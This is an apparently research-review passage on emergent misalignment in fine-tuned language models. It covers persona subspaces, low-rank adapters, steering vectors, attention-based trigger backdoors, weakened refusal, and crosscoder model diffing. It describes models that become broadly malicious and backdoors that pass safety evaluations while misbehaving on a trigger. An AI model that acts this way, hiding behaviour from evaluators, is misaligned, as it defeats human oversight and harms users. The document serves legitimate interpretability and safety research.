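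Their activation measurements suggest that the models moved different distances in nearly the same direction. They measured how fine-tuning shifted each model along seven directions for traits such as honesty and power-seeking. The shifts at rank 4 and rank 128 pointed in nearly the same direction as at rank 16. For the harmful datasets, the shifts from full fine-tuning and from adapters had a cosine similarity of at least 0.91. Full fine-tuning reached its final position along the main direction within about 10 steps, while the adapters took about 60. Each run used only 1,000 examples, so the lowest-rank adapters may not have trained far enough. This would put them on the rising part of a dose curve, where misalignment increases with capacity.

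### The distance and capacity account

Drake and Eberstadt attribute these results to the capacity of the fine-tuning method and the distance between the task and broad misalignment in the model's representations. They call insecure code a covert task, because its answers never state a harmful intent, and bad medical advice an overt task.

The explanation relies on a persona direction in the residual stream, calculated by subtracting the average activation during aligned answers from the average during misaligned ones. Writing insecure code is far from this direction. A low-capacity method can't easily build a separate mechanism for the task, so it strengthens the persona, which also makes insecure code somewhat more likely. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to build the separate mechanism and can do so without strengthening the persona. Bad medical advice is closer to broad misalignment,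 so learning to give it causes broad misalignment whatever the method's capacity.

Loss measurements support part of this account. Before fine-tuning, moving the instruction-tuned model's activations toward the persona lowered its loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, while moving them in a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning on the code, the slope was about −0.004, so moving toward the persona no longer helped with the task. The activation shift from training had a cosine similarity with the persona direction of 0.17 for a rank-1 adapter, 0.05 for a rank-64 adapter, and −0.10 for full fine-tuning.

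Both measurements have caveats. The slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep, yet secure code caused almost no misalignment. The account is incomplete without an explanation of why the remaining difference matters so much. When Drake and Eberstadt measured the activations on a separate set of answers, the shifts in the instruction-tuned model pointed away from the persona at every rank. Full fine-tuning still moved the activations furthest from the persona, so the order of the two methods is more reliable than the claim that adapters move toward the persona.

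They also tested two simpler explanations, and the results supported neither. The first was that misalignment depends only on how openly harmful the training data is. Independent ratings ranked extreme sports advice as the most explicit, risky financial advice second and bad medical advice last, but full fine-tuning produced misalignment rates of 6.4%, 13.9% and 21.7%, respectively. The second was that misalignment appears briefly during full fine-tuning on code and then disappears, but the rate stayed at or below 0.75% at every saved step.

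Another test penalized large weight changes, to check whether full fine-tuning avoided misalignment by moving the weights further. Misalignment stayed near 1% or below at every penalty strength, which suggests that it did not. But even the mildest penalty cut the rate of insecure code from 9.9% to 1.1%. This weakens the evidence, because a model that has barely learned the task is unlikely to adopt a persona to perform it.

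The account lacks a good independent measure of distance. The direct geometric measure barely separates medical advice from code, so Drake and Eberstadt use the loss slopes instead. After full fine-tuning, ranking four datasets by slope size gave the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate. But this comparison covers only four datasets, with one run each, and measuring the slope in a model that is already misaligned doesn't show that the slope could have predicted the misalignment. The account correctly predicted that adapters trained on bad medical advice would cause broad misalignment, though earlier work with adapters had already made this likely.

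Capacity doesn't explain the differences between models either. Rank-1 adapters also had little capacity in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, but training them on insecure code caused almost no misalignment. At 7 billion parameters, moving toward the persona didn't lower the loss on insecure code. This fits the shortcut account but doesn't explain why the shortcut appears only in the larger model. Gemma-2-27B learned to write more insecure code with only a borderline rise in misalignment. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned from the same data, but OpenAI hasn't said whether its fine-tuning changes all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that code may be closer to misalignment in GPT-4o, but no one outside OpenAI can measure that.

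A low-rank adapter is enough to cause broad misalignment, but experiments with bad medical advice show that a low rank isn't required. The evidence that a low rank can favor misalignment comes mainly from experiments with insecure code and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, where the effect may be partly due to the amount of training. A better test would train adapters of each rank to the same loss, with several seeds and more than one model family.

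A single rank-1 adapter can make a model give malicious answers about marriage, money and political power. The adapter adds only one direction to the residual stream, so it can't store separate answers for each topic. The later layers must produce the different answers in response to the same direction.

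## Why a small update can have a broad effect

A rank-1 adapter can affect answers on every subject most simply by adding about the same amount of one direction at every token. Its output is α·b·(a·x), so if a·x hardly varies, the adapter adds nearly the same vector to the residual stream each time. Researchers call a vector added this way a steering vector, and they can also add one to a model without fine-tuning it.

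In a layer that computes Wh + c, where the constant c is the layer's bias, adding m copies of a vector v gives

Wh + c + mv

This is the same as replacing c with c + mv. For this reason, *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats steering as a special case of changing a model's parameters, closely related to LoRA. A rank-1 adapter can also vary how much of the vector it adds depending on the input, but this doesn't always matter. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) uses fixed vectors to approximate the effect of reinforcement learning on image and video generators, and adapters of the same size had no detectable advantage over them.

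### Adapters that behave like steering vectors

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for constant pushes in language models. Out-of-context reasoning is when a fine-tuned model uses information that its training examples only imply. In one task, they trained Google's Gemma 3 12B to pick the risky option in many made-up scenarios, without labeling which option was risky, and then asked it about its attitude to risk. In two other tasks, they trained the model on distances from an unnamed city or outputs of an unnamed function, then asked it to identify the city or describe the function.

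An adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer usually worked at least as well as adapters in every layer. One test compared the vectors that this adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly every pair of these 40 vectors had a cosine similarity close to 1 or −1, although the adapter's rank of 64 allowed up to 64 independent directions.

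Parallel vectors can still differ in length and sign, so this alone doesn't show that the push is constant. Better evidence comes from training a single vector with no adapter. In the risk, city and function tasks, such a vector did as well as the adapters or better. However, Wang and colleagues added it only at the last token before the answer in the risk task. In the other two tasks they added it only at the code name for the city or function, so the experimenters chose the condition for applying the vector.

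Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already represents the general concept, such as caution, and that many of its later computations use this representation. A push toward the concept would then help with the training task and also change everything else that depends on the concept. The vector from a model trained to choose safe options fits this explanation, since it pointed toward words such as "cautious" and "lowering" in several languages. The function task fits less well, because vectors from different training runs had little similarity to one another or to the vector found by subtracting the code name's activation from the real function's. Quite different vectors can evidently have the same effect, so an effective vector doesn't necessarily show how the model represents a concept.

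### A constant push with a conditional effect

A constant vector can produce a backdoor, which is a behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, even though the vector is the same with and without the trigger. Wang and colleagues trained a vector to make the model take risks only after a trigger, and always added it at the last token. With this vector, the model chose correctly on nearly all new examples of the same kind.

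Their explanation involves attention. At the last token, each attention head computes a query from the residual stream h and compares it with a key from every earlier token. The larger the dot product, the more information the head takes from that token. Adding v to the stream changes the score for a token with key k, ignoring normalization, to

(W_Q·h)·k + (W_Q·v)·k

If the second term is large for the trigger's key, the head attends to the trigger whenever it is present and picks up information that favors risk. Without the trigger, no key matches and the vector has little effect. Although the vector is constant, the model's existing attention weights make its effect depend on the trigger.

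To test this, they ran the model with the vector but restored the original queries at the last token. When they did this in all layers, the trigger no longer worked. They call this evidence preliminary. Models trained with either vectors or adapters also failed to report that they had a backdoor, so the vector produced the conditional behavior without the self-knowledge the task was meant to test.

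A model with a constant push could therefore behave normally on the standard questions in a safety evaluation but badly when a prompt contains something the push makes it attend to. This might partly explain why the models trained on educational insecure code misbehaved mainly after a mention of class materials, but confirming it would require attention experiments on those models.

### Models that describe their own training

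In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the same analysis to behavioral self-awareness, a model's ability to describe a behavior it learned without being given a description. For example, they trained a model to write insecure code and then asked it whether its code was secure. They also trained a model to trick users into saying "ring" or "spring" and then asked it which word it wanted to hear. The table gives the share of answers that a classifier counted as self-aware.

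| What they added to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Fixed vector taken from the rank-1 adapter's effect | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

A fixed vector recovers nearly all of the rank-1 adapter's effect. "Self-awareness" may be too strong a word for some of that effect, because several questions call for a one-word answer. A vector that makes "insecure" or "risk" more likely would score well on those questions whether or not the model is self-aware.

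The vectors were also specific to their tasks. When Bozoukov and colleagues trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky choices and on insecure code, the directions for the two tasks had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. Vectors from one task produced self-aware answers to the other task's questions only 10% to 22% of the time. Adding a constant vector therefore doesn't necessarily have a broad effect. If it causes misalignment on every subject, the breadth must come from the direction that training finds and from how the rest of the model processes it.

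### Thirteen trained numbers

Mathematics provides an extreme case of a small update that draws out a large existing ability. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed a version of LoRA called TinyLoRA that can train as little as one number. It starts from the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix W and keeps only the strongest directions, usually two:

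W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_u P_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from W, and the P's are fixed random matrices, here 2 × 2. Training adjusts only the v's, which many weight matrices can share. With two directions, the update to each weight matrix has rank at most 2, but it isn't sparse because it changes weights throughout the model.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K math problems, either by reinforcement learning that rewarded each correct final answer or by supervised fine-tuning on written solutions.

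| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. These bytes and a short program set a very low upper limit on what Vergara-Browne and colleagues call C(T | θ), the information about the task that the original model lacked.

Part of the larger gain on GSM8K may reflect how the first test prompted or scored the model, because a second set of results in the same paper shows a rise only from 88.2% to 91.8% after training 13 numbers. The harder tests are better evidence. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so the small update achieved about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. However, the untrained and full fine-tuning scores come from an earlier paper by other researchers.

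Morris and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised training to how much information the model must absorb. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per answer, all of it about success at the task. A written solution contains far more information, mostly about incidental wording, and supervised training pushes the model to fit all of it. They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and only needed a change of style, such as writing longer solutions. The results vary by model family. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters, and Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems.

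Later work used the method on ten models from four families. *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) replaced reinforcement learning with a search that needs no gradients. A statistical model proposes values for the trained numbers, the language model attempts a batch of problems with them, and the score guides the next proposal. When at most four numbers were trained, the search matched or exceeded the gains from reinforcement learning overall. If a search like this finds useful settings, they can't be very rare.

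Fixed vectors also work for reasoning. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, froze all of a model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one steering vector per layer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K from 66.0% to 87.2%, matching full training. The pretrained version went from 1.1% to 70.4%, compared with 76.5% for full training and 74.2% for rank-4 adapters. The scoring required answers in a particular format, so much of the rise from 1.1% could come from learning that format. The remaining gap to full training and adapters suggests that an update that adapts to the input can do some things that a constant vector can't.

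These results don't carry over directly to emergent misalignment, because the usual experiments on it use supervised fine-tuning, training a model to imitate bad answers. An update of 13 numbers achieved the least with that kind of training.

### Steering vectors from misaligned models

Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can also make it more harmful. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 6,000 coding requests. They averaged the difference in activations at each layer and added three times this average to the original model's activations at selected layers. The steered model gave coherent harmful answers in all 16 categories of two benchmarks, and more often overall than the fine-tuned model. Vectors from models trained on bad medical,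 financial and sports advice also increased harmful answers. The effect also appeared in Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, though its strength varied a lot.

However, the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so the experiment shows weakened refusal, not emergent misalignment. Refusal may also be easy to disrupt, since even random vectors weakened it in a 2025 study by Korznikov and colleagues, which Cao and colleagues cite. They also cite a 2025 study by Dunefsky and Cohan that is closer to emergent misalignment, in which vectors trained to make a model write vulnerable code also led to harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

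### A persona subspace found before any bad training

For a constant push to cause misbehavior on every subject, later layers must already respond to it in a suitable way. Nadaf looked for the target of the push in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any fine-tuning on bad data. The method keeps the text the same and changes only the description of its author:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt, the set of instructions that comes before a conversation.
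2. The model then reads this same answer twice. One system prompt describes "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance", and the other describes a careful and helpful writer.
3. The residual stream, averaged over the answer's tokens, gives one vector for each reading. Subtracting the careful vector from the reckless one leaves the effect of the description.

Twelve questions and 24 layers give 288 difference vectors for each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. The four strongest singular directions of each set form that domain's persona subspace.

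The four subspaces are similar, with an average overlap of 0.513, calculated with essentially the same formula as mode subspace overlap. Two random subspaces of this size would have an expected overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the measured overlap is 657 times as large.

Exceeding chance is a weak test here, as it was for the rank of an update. Nadaf also built subspaces from differences in writing style, such as formal and casual, and from differences in topic. Their overlaps across domains were 0.801 and 0.455, or about 1,025 and 580 times chance, so the factor of 657 is weak evidence of anything specific to personas. Comparing the persona subspace directly with the other two is more informative. Nadaf combined the four domains into one eight-dimensional subspace for each kind of contrast. The persona subspace overlapped the topic subspace by only 0.097 and the style subspace by 0.182,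 which means about 82% of it lies outside the style directions.

Nadaf suggests that the model keeps a compressed representation of who is writing, because an author who is reckless about one subject tends to be reckless about others. Competently written bad advice would then be evidence about the author, and fine-tuning on it would change the author the model assumes on every subject. This agrees with Betley and colleagues' explanation of why the educational version of the insecure code caused so little misalignment.

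A test of the first training step modestly supports this interpretation. It measured how far one step would shift the model's preference toward misaligned answers on unrelated questions. Insecure code produced a larger shift than the educational version in 69% of question groups, but the difference was only about 7% of the shift common to both. Relative to the size of the step, ordinary, harmless chat produced a larger shift than either, so most of the initial shift evidently has nothing to do with bad intent.

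### Removing the subspace and adding it

To find out whether fine-tuning uses these directions, Nadaf removed them from the residual stream h at three layers throughout training on bad advice:

h′ = h − UUᵀh

Here the columns of U are the four persona directions at that layer. Removing them reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, with none in any of 83 groups of questions. Removing four random directions left the share at 27.5%. This control matches the number of directions but not how strongly the model uses them. Four random directions out of 5,120 normally carry almost no signal, so removing them would have little effect.

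A more serious problem is that the model also stopped giving the bad advice. Its score for learning the narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0.000. That score is based on the same alignment scores as the main result, so anything that makes all answers more aligned will lower it automatically. A model trained on harmless data with the same directions removed still learned its task fully, which suggests that the restriction doesn't prevent learning in general. Nadaf doesn't count this as independent evidence, however, because that task is also measured with the alignment scores. Removing the directions may have stopped training on bad advice from causing broad misalignment, or it may have left the model unable to portray a bad adviser at all. Orgad and colleagues' pruning better separated learning the bad advice from becoming broadly misaligned, since their pruned models still learned the advice.

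In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning. Larger additions raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0.0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of answers remained coherent. With the largest of these additions, the model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions. A random vector of the same length had no effect. Still, the directions come from descriptions of a reckless and harmful writer, so it isn't very surprising that adding them makes the model write like one. The result shows that an aligned model contains a small set of directions that can produce broad misalignment. Together with the removal experiment, it makes a reasonable case that fine-tuning works through the same directions.

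It probably isn't the only target. Nadaf also removed the directions from a model after its bad training had finished, and only while it was generating answers. Misalignment fell by 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%). The remaining misalignment may depend on other mechanisms, or the removal may be less effective at that stage. Attempts to edit the corresponding directions in the weights left the misalignment in place, as a later section explains.

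The persona directions also overlap with a direction that tracks how much the model is acting as an assistant (mean cosine 0.565). Removing them might therefore have reduced misalignment only by changing how the model plays its usual role. Nadaf removed the assistant direction from the persona directions and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was again 0.0%. The overlap is therefore unlikely to explain the result, but the model may still have lost the ability to play bad characters in general.

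Nadaf also found that the updates of three misaligned models share eight weight directions, and that the model's loss curves about 6.9 times as sharply along these as along random ones. A small step in a sharply curved direction changes the model's output more than the same step elsewhere, which may help explain why a small update can be enough. But fine-tuning on harmless data may also favor sharply curved directions, and Nadaf didn't test this or measure how the eight directions relate to the persona subspace.

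### Moving a direction from one model to another

Nadaf's starting model had already been through alignment training, so those experiments can't show whether the persona subspace came from pretraining. Drake and Eberstadt provide evidence on this from Qwen2.5-32B. They took persona directions from models fine-tuned on insecure code and added each one to a model that shared only pretraining with its source. They added the direction from the instruction-tuned lineage to the untouched pretrained model, and the direction from the pretrained lineage to an instruction-tuned model that had been fine-tuned on secure code.

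The transplant made 2.83% of answers misaligned on average across three training seeds. The controls gave lower rates, about 1.1% for random directions of the same length and 0.38% for a sentiment direction. A fourth seed produced too few misaligned answers to define a direction. The effect is small, but it appeared on all eight questions, and the misaligned answers were all prose.

The direction came from answers to the same eight questions, so the researchers also tested the pretrained model on twenty new ones. The rate was 6.3% with the transplant, 3.4% with a random direction and 3.8% with nothing added. The pretrained model can evidently respond to the direction, so at least part of the target doesn't depend on alignment training. The researchers caution that modern pretraining data may contain text written by aligned models, so the target could still come partly from earlier assistants.

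Drake and Eberstadt also added the direction to the original instruction-tuned model, the parent of the models that became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code. None of its 800 answers to the standard questions were misaligned, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that the direction is a simple switch. A second persona vector, which they built in the parent from contrasting descriptions of character, made 11.5% of its answers misaligned at the same strength. They suggest, but haven't tested, that the first direction includes parts specific to the fine-tuned model that don't represent misalignment in the parent. If so, fine-tuning did more than add this one vector. Rank-32 adapters in every layer could also change how later layers respond to an added vector, and adding the vector to the parent doesn't reproduce those changes.

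Findings also differ on how much different kinds of bad data have in common. Nadaf found that training on bad medical, financial and sports advice shifted activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Drake and Eberstadt compared persona directions from four kinds of data after whitening, which rescales activations so that no direction dominates just because it varies a lot. The similarity was 0.27 between code and medical advice and 0.03 to 0.12 for the other pairs, while repeated training on the same code gave 0.75 to 0.84. Whitening reduced the similarity between financial and sports advice from 0.57 to 0.04.

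The two papers disagree partly because they measured different things. Nadaf compared the shifts that fine-tuning caused, while Drake and Eberstadt compared the differences between misaligned and aligned answers. Nadaf's random adapters are also an easy baseline to beat, because three models trained on similar-looking advice might shift alike even if the advice were good. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a partly shared subspace, with each kind of data using a largely distinct direction inside it.

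### Attention heads that three misaligned models share

If different bad datasets reach the same target, the resulting models should also share some of the components that carry the signal. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, tested this on three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports advice. They found a misalignment direction at layer 23 for each copy. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original toward that direction.

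They ranked 368 heads in this way and kept the top five for each model. Three heads appeared in all three lists. Random lists of five would almost never share even one head, though this kind of test favors heads close to layer 23. To check that the heads matter for behavior, they had each model generate answers with the outputs of its top five heads replaced by those from the original model.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
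|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained as coherent as before. The shared heads were also partly interchangeable between models. When Haseeb and Tahir put the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model into another, they recovered 59% to 119% of those heads' usual effect on the second model's preference for misaligned answers.

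This fits a common target, but it doesn't show where fine-tuning made the important change. A head's output depends on earlier layers, so these heads may only pass on a change that adapters made there. The generation test used only nine questions, and the answers that defined the misalignment directions all came from the medical model. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on good medical advice, and its preferences barely changed when they replaced the medical model's top heads. Ranking that model's own heads would be a stronger check, because ordinary advice might rely on the same three heads.

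The persona experiments, the transplant and the shared heads all used Qwen2.5 models, at 14, 32 and 3 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues worked with Gemma, and Cao and colleagues with several families, so constant pushes clearly occur outside Qwen. But their experiments tested out-of-context reasoning and compliance with harmful requests. It is much less certain whether other families have a persona subspace that bad fine-tuning data activates, especially since insecure code did not cause broad misalignment in most of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tried.

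## What comparing features before and after fine-tuning finds

The experiments on persona directions began with a guess about what fine-tuning changes, but model diffing doesn't need one. It splits the model's activations before and after fine-tuning into thousands of features and looks for those that differ. If fine-tuning mostly activates mechanisms the model already has, the features behind a new behavior should be present before fine-tuning.

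### One dictionary for two models

A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation h with a weighted sum of directions from its dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D + b

Each d is a fixed direction, and b is a constant vector. Each f is a number that gives the feature's strength on the current token, and it is zero for most features. Training improves reconstruction accuracy while keeping the number of active features low. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

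A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this for two models at once. Each feature has a single strength fⱼ, computed from both models' activations on the same text, but a separate direction for each model. The original training loss is

½‖error_base‖ + ½‖error_chat‖ + μ Σ fⱼ(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖)

The last term, an L1 penalty, makes active features costly, and μ sets how costly. A feature that helps to reconstruct only the chat model has no use for its base vector, so that vector should shrink toward zero. The relative size of the two vectors therefore indicates whether a feature is shared:

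Δ_norm = ½(1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

The value is 0.5 when the vectors are equally long and 1 when the base vector is zero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a feature shared if its value is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is at least 0.9. A chat-only feature can therefore still have a base vector up to a fifth as long as its chat vector.

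### Why shared features can look new

They compared the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer, using a dictionary of 73,728 features. With the L1 penalty, 53,569 features were classified as shared and 3,176 (4%) as chat-only. Most of the apparently chat-only features were artifacts of the penalty, so this count overstates how many features chat tuning added. The penalty can produce these artifacts in two ways.

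Complete shrinkage can occur when a concept is present in both models but weaker in the base model. If the penalty on the concept's base vector outweighs the gain in accuracy from keeping it, training sets the vector to zero, and the concept ends up in the base model's reconstruction error.

The other is latent decoupling, in which the dictionary splits one shared concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature. Suppose the concept has strength 2 and both vectors have length 1. The penalty is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 for a single shared feature and 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 for two separate features, so it does not favor the shared one.

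To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues take a supposedly chat-only feature and find the multiple β of its contribution that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and compute

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Fitting the reconstruction and the reconstruction error separately shows which artifact is responsible.

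To fix this, they use BatchTopK, which drops the penalty on vector length and keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, here an average of 100 per token. A concept split across two features now counts twice toward that limit, while a shared feature counts once, so training favors the shared feature. The table shows how many features each method marks as specific to the fine-tuned model and what share of them have a ratio above 0.6.

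| Fine-tuned model | L1: marked as new | Of these, false | BatchTopK: marked as new | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none |

The correction strengthens the claim that chat tuning adds few features, but 134 isn't a reliable count of them because the total depends heavily on the cutoff. In the same BatchTopK dictionary for Gemma, 301 features have ratios below 0.2 and 979 have ratios below 0.4, though even 979 is only 1.3% of the dictionary.

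BatchTopK is also biased toward shared features. It favors a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found the same bias when they compared Llama with Qwen. Even the 500 features weighted most heavily toward Llama had, on average, 11% of their combined vector length on the Qwen side. Their alternative reserves part of the dictionary for each model and fixes the other model's vectors at zero. On synthetic data with known answers, this recovered more of the truly exclusive features but usually produced more false ones too.

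### Refusal among the chat-specific features

Several of the features that remain after the correction relate to refusal. Four activate on different kinds of problematic message, including requests for harmful instructions and remarks that rely on stereotypes. A fifth activates after the model has refused. Others activate on false claims by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, or requests for a summary.

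The refusal features affect the model's responses. When Minder and colleagues strengthened the harmful-instructions feature and asked Gemma how to make cheese, it replied that it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. Strengthening the stereotype feature instead produced a warning about harmful stereotypes. In both cases, the model still went on to discuss cheese-making.

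This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence that pretrained models already refuse some requests and that those refusals depend on a small set of units. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept that chat tuning created from an old one that now responds to different text. For example, a pretrained model might represent refusal only once a refusal has begun, while the chat model might represent it as soon as it processes the request.

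The chat format may account for some of the other apparently new features. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's. Pretraining does little to make a model represent anything at those tokens.

To measure how much of the chat model's behavior these features explain, Minder and colleagues added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and compared the predictions with those of the real chat model. Adding every feature in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens they measured, but only 59% over whole answers. Of the 3,176 features with the highest Δ_norm, the top half closed 50% of the early gap and the bottom half 6%. So the most chat-specific features matter, particularly in the opening words, where Qi and colleagues had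 found that alignment has most of its effect. Over whole answers, the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct had slightly more effect than the part it captured, so a list of features drawn from this dictionary leaves out much of what chat tuning did.

### Ten narrowly trained models

BatchTopK found no new features in the medical and reasoning models. Either narrower fine-tuning creates none, or the method misses them. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Delta-Crosscoder* that the method misses them, because a rare or weak change contributes little to the reconstruction error and common features shared by both models take the available places.

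They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and add a loss term for the difference itself:

‖(h_after − h_before) − Σ fⱼ(dⱼ_after − dⱼ_before)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features, so shared features can't account for the change. Each model also answers 100,000 general prompts, and both models then process all the answers, to make the change easier to detect.

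They tested the method on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment from bad medical, financial or sports advice. Two had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking cakes and one about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Another gave hints about a secret word, and the last preferred cats after training on sequences of numbers. In each model, they steered with the three features that had the most lopsided vectors. At least one of the three had a relevant effect in every model. An older type of crosscoder succeeded in six models, and ordinary BatchTopK versions succeeded in four or five.

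Two features stood out in the misaligned models. Strengthening the first increased misaligned answers, even in the original model. Weakening it in the fine-tuned model reduced misalignment, but the effect was smaller. The second feature controlled refusal. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless requests, and weakening it made them comply with harmful ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice had evidently affected both of the safety behaviors that Domingues and colleagues distinguish.

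To check for false discoveries, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative vector sizes all stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal, so the method doesn't produce false differences. But this control is as easy to pass as the comparison of an update with random noise. The cake-baking model is more informative. A single feature explained most of its change too, so a very short list of changed features isn't specific to misalignment.

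The cake model also weakens the common inference that behavior produced by steering was already dormant in the original model. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed once the feature was added. Other researchers invented that claim for the training documents, so the original model is unlikely to have held it as a dormant belief. When adding a feature from a fine-tuned model makes the original model misbehave, the feature could likewise be introducing behavior that fine-tuning created. The inference is safer when the steering direction comes from the original model alone.

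### What unrelated text reveals about training

Finding out what a model was fine-tuned on may not require a dictionary. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random web texts through models before and after fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated these average differences into words with Patchscope, a method of inserting a vector into a prompt and reading the model's next-token predictions. They also added the vectors to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests.

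For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke, the steered model promoted high-growth stocks. Across four types of model organism, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training subject, even though the web texts were unrelated to it.

An agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each of 33 models had learned. With these results and five questions to the models, it identified the broad training objective in 91% of cases. The best agent without these results did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces were still readable when the models were compared with the pretrained model, even though that difference also included all of the chat training.

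The trace could be part of the mechanism behind the new behavior, or a side effect of training on thousands of similar documents. If every document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely at every token. To test this, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the trace with the original model's. In three models fine-tuned on false facts, this made predictions on the training documents worse. On ordinary web text, predictions improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected from overfitting. The Gemma model's predictions on web text got slightly worse, but replacing its activation along other directions had a similar effect.

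They also diluted the training data by mixing the 40,000 false-fact documents with ordinary web text, from a tenth as much to twice as much. Adding a tenth as much weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the agents on average failed to identify even the general subject. The Qwen and Gemma models still learned most of the false facts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline with the smallest amount of web text, but the model also learned the facts less well.

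Two of the three models kept most of the behavior after losing most of the trace, which suggests that much of the trace comes from the repetitive data. Ordinary chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no trace. However, the dilution experiment didn't include the misaligned models, so we don't know how much of their trace would remain if dilution left the misalignment intact.

The result also suggests that some of the constant shift in activations from adapters that behave like steering vectors may reflect the training subject rather than the behavior of interest. A model organism trained on one narrow dataset could therefore make fine-tuning look more compact than it is when the data are varied.

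Dilution may also hide the trace from one method without removing it. *Diff Mining* (2026), which compares the two models' predictions instead of their activations, found more relevant words at every mixing ratio up to twice as much added text. Mixing in conversations seems to help less than mixing in web text. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), it only partly reduced the artifacts and made the cake-baking model's activations look even less natural. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained the same unusual behaviors with up to seven recipes and found that how easy a model organism is to interpret depends strongly on the recipe. Some apparent properties of a behavior may therefore come from how researchers instilled it.

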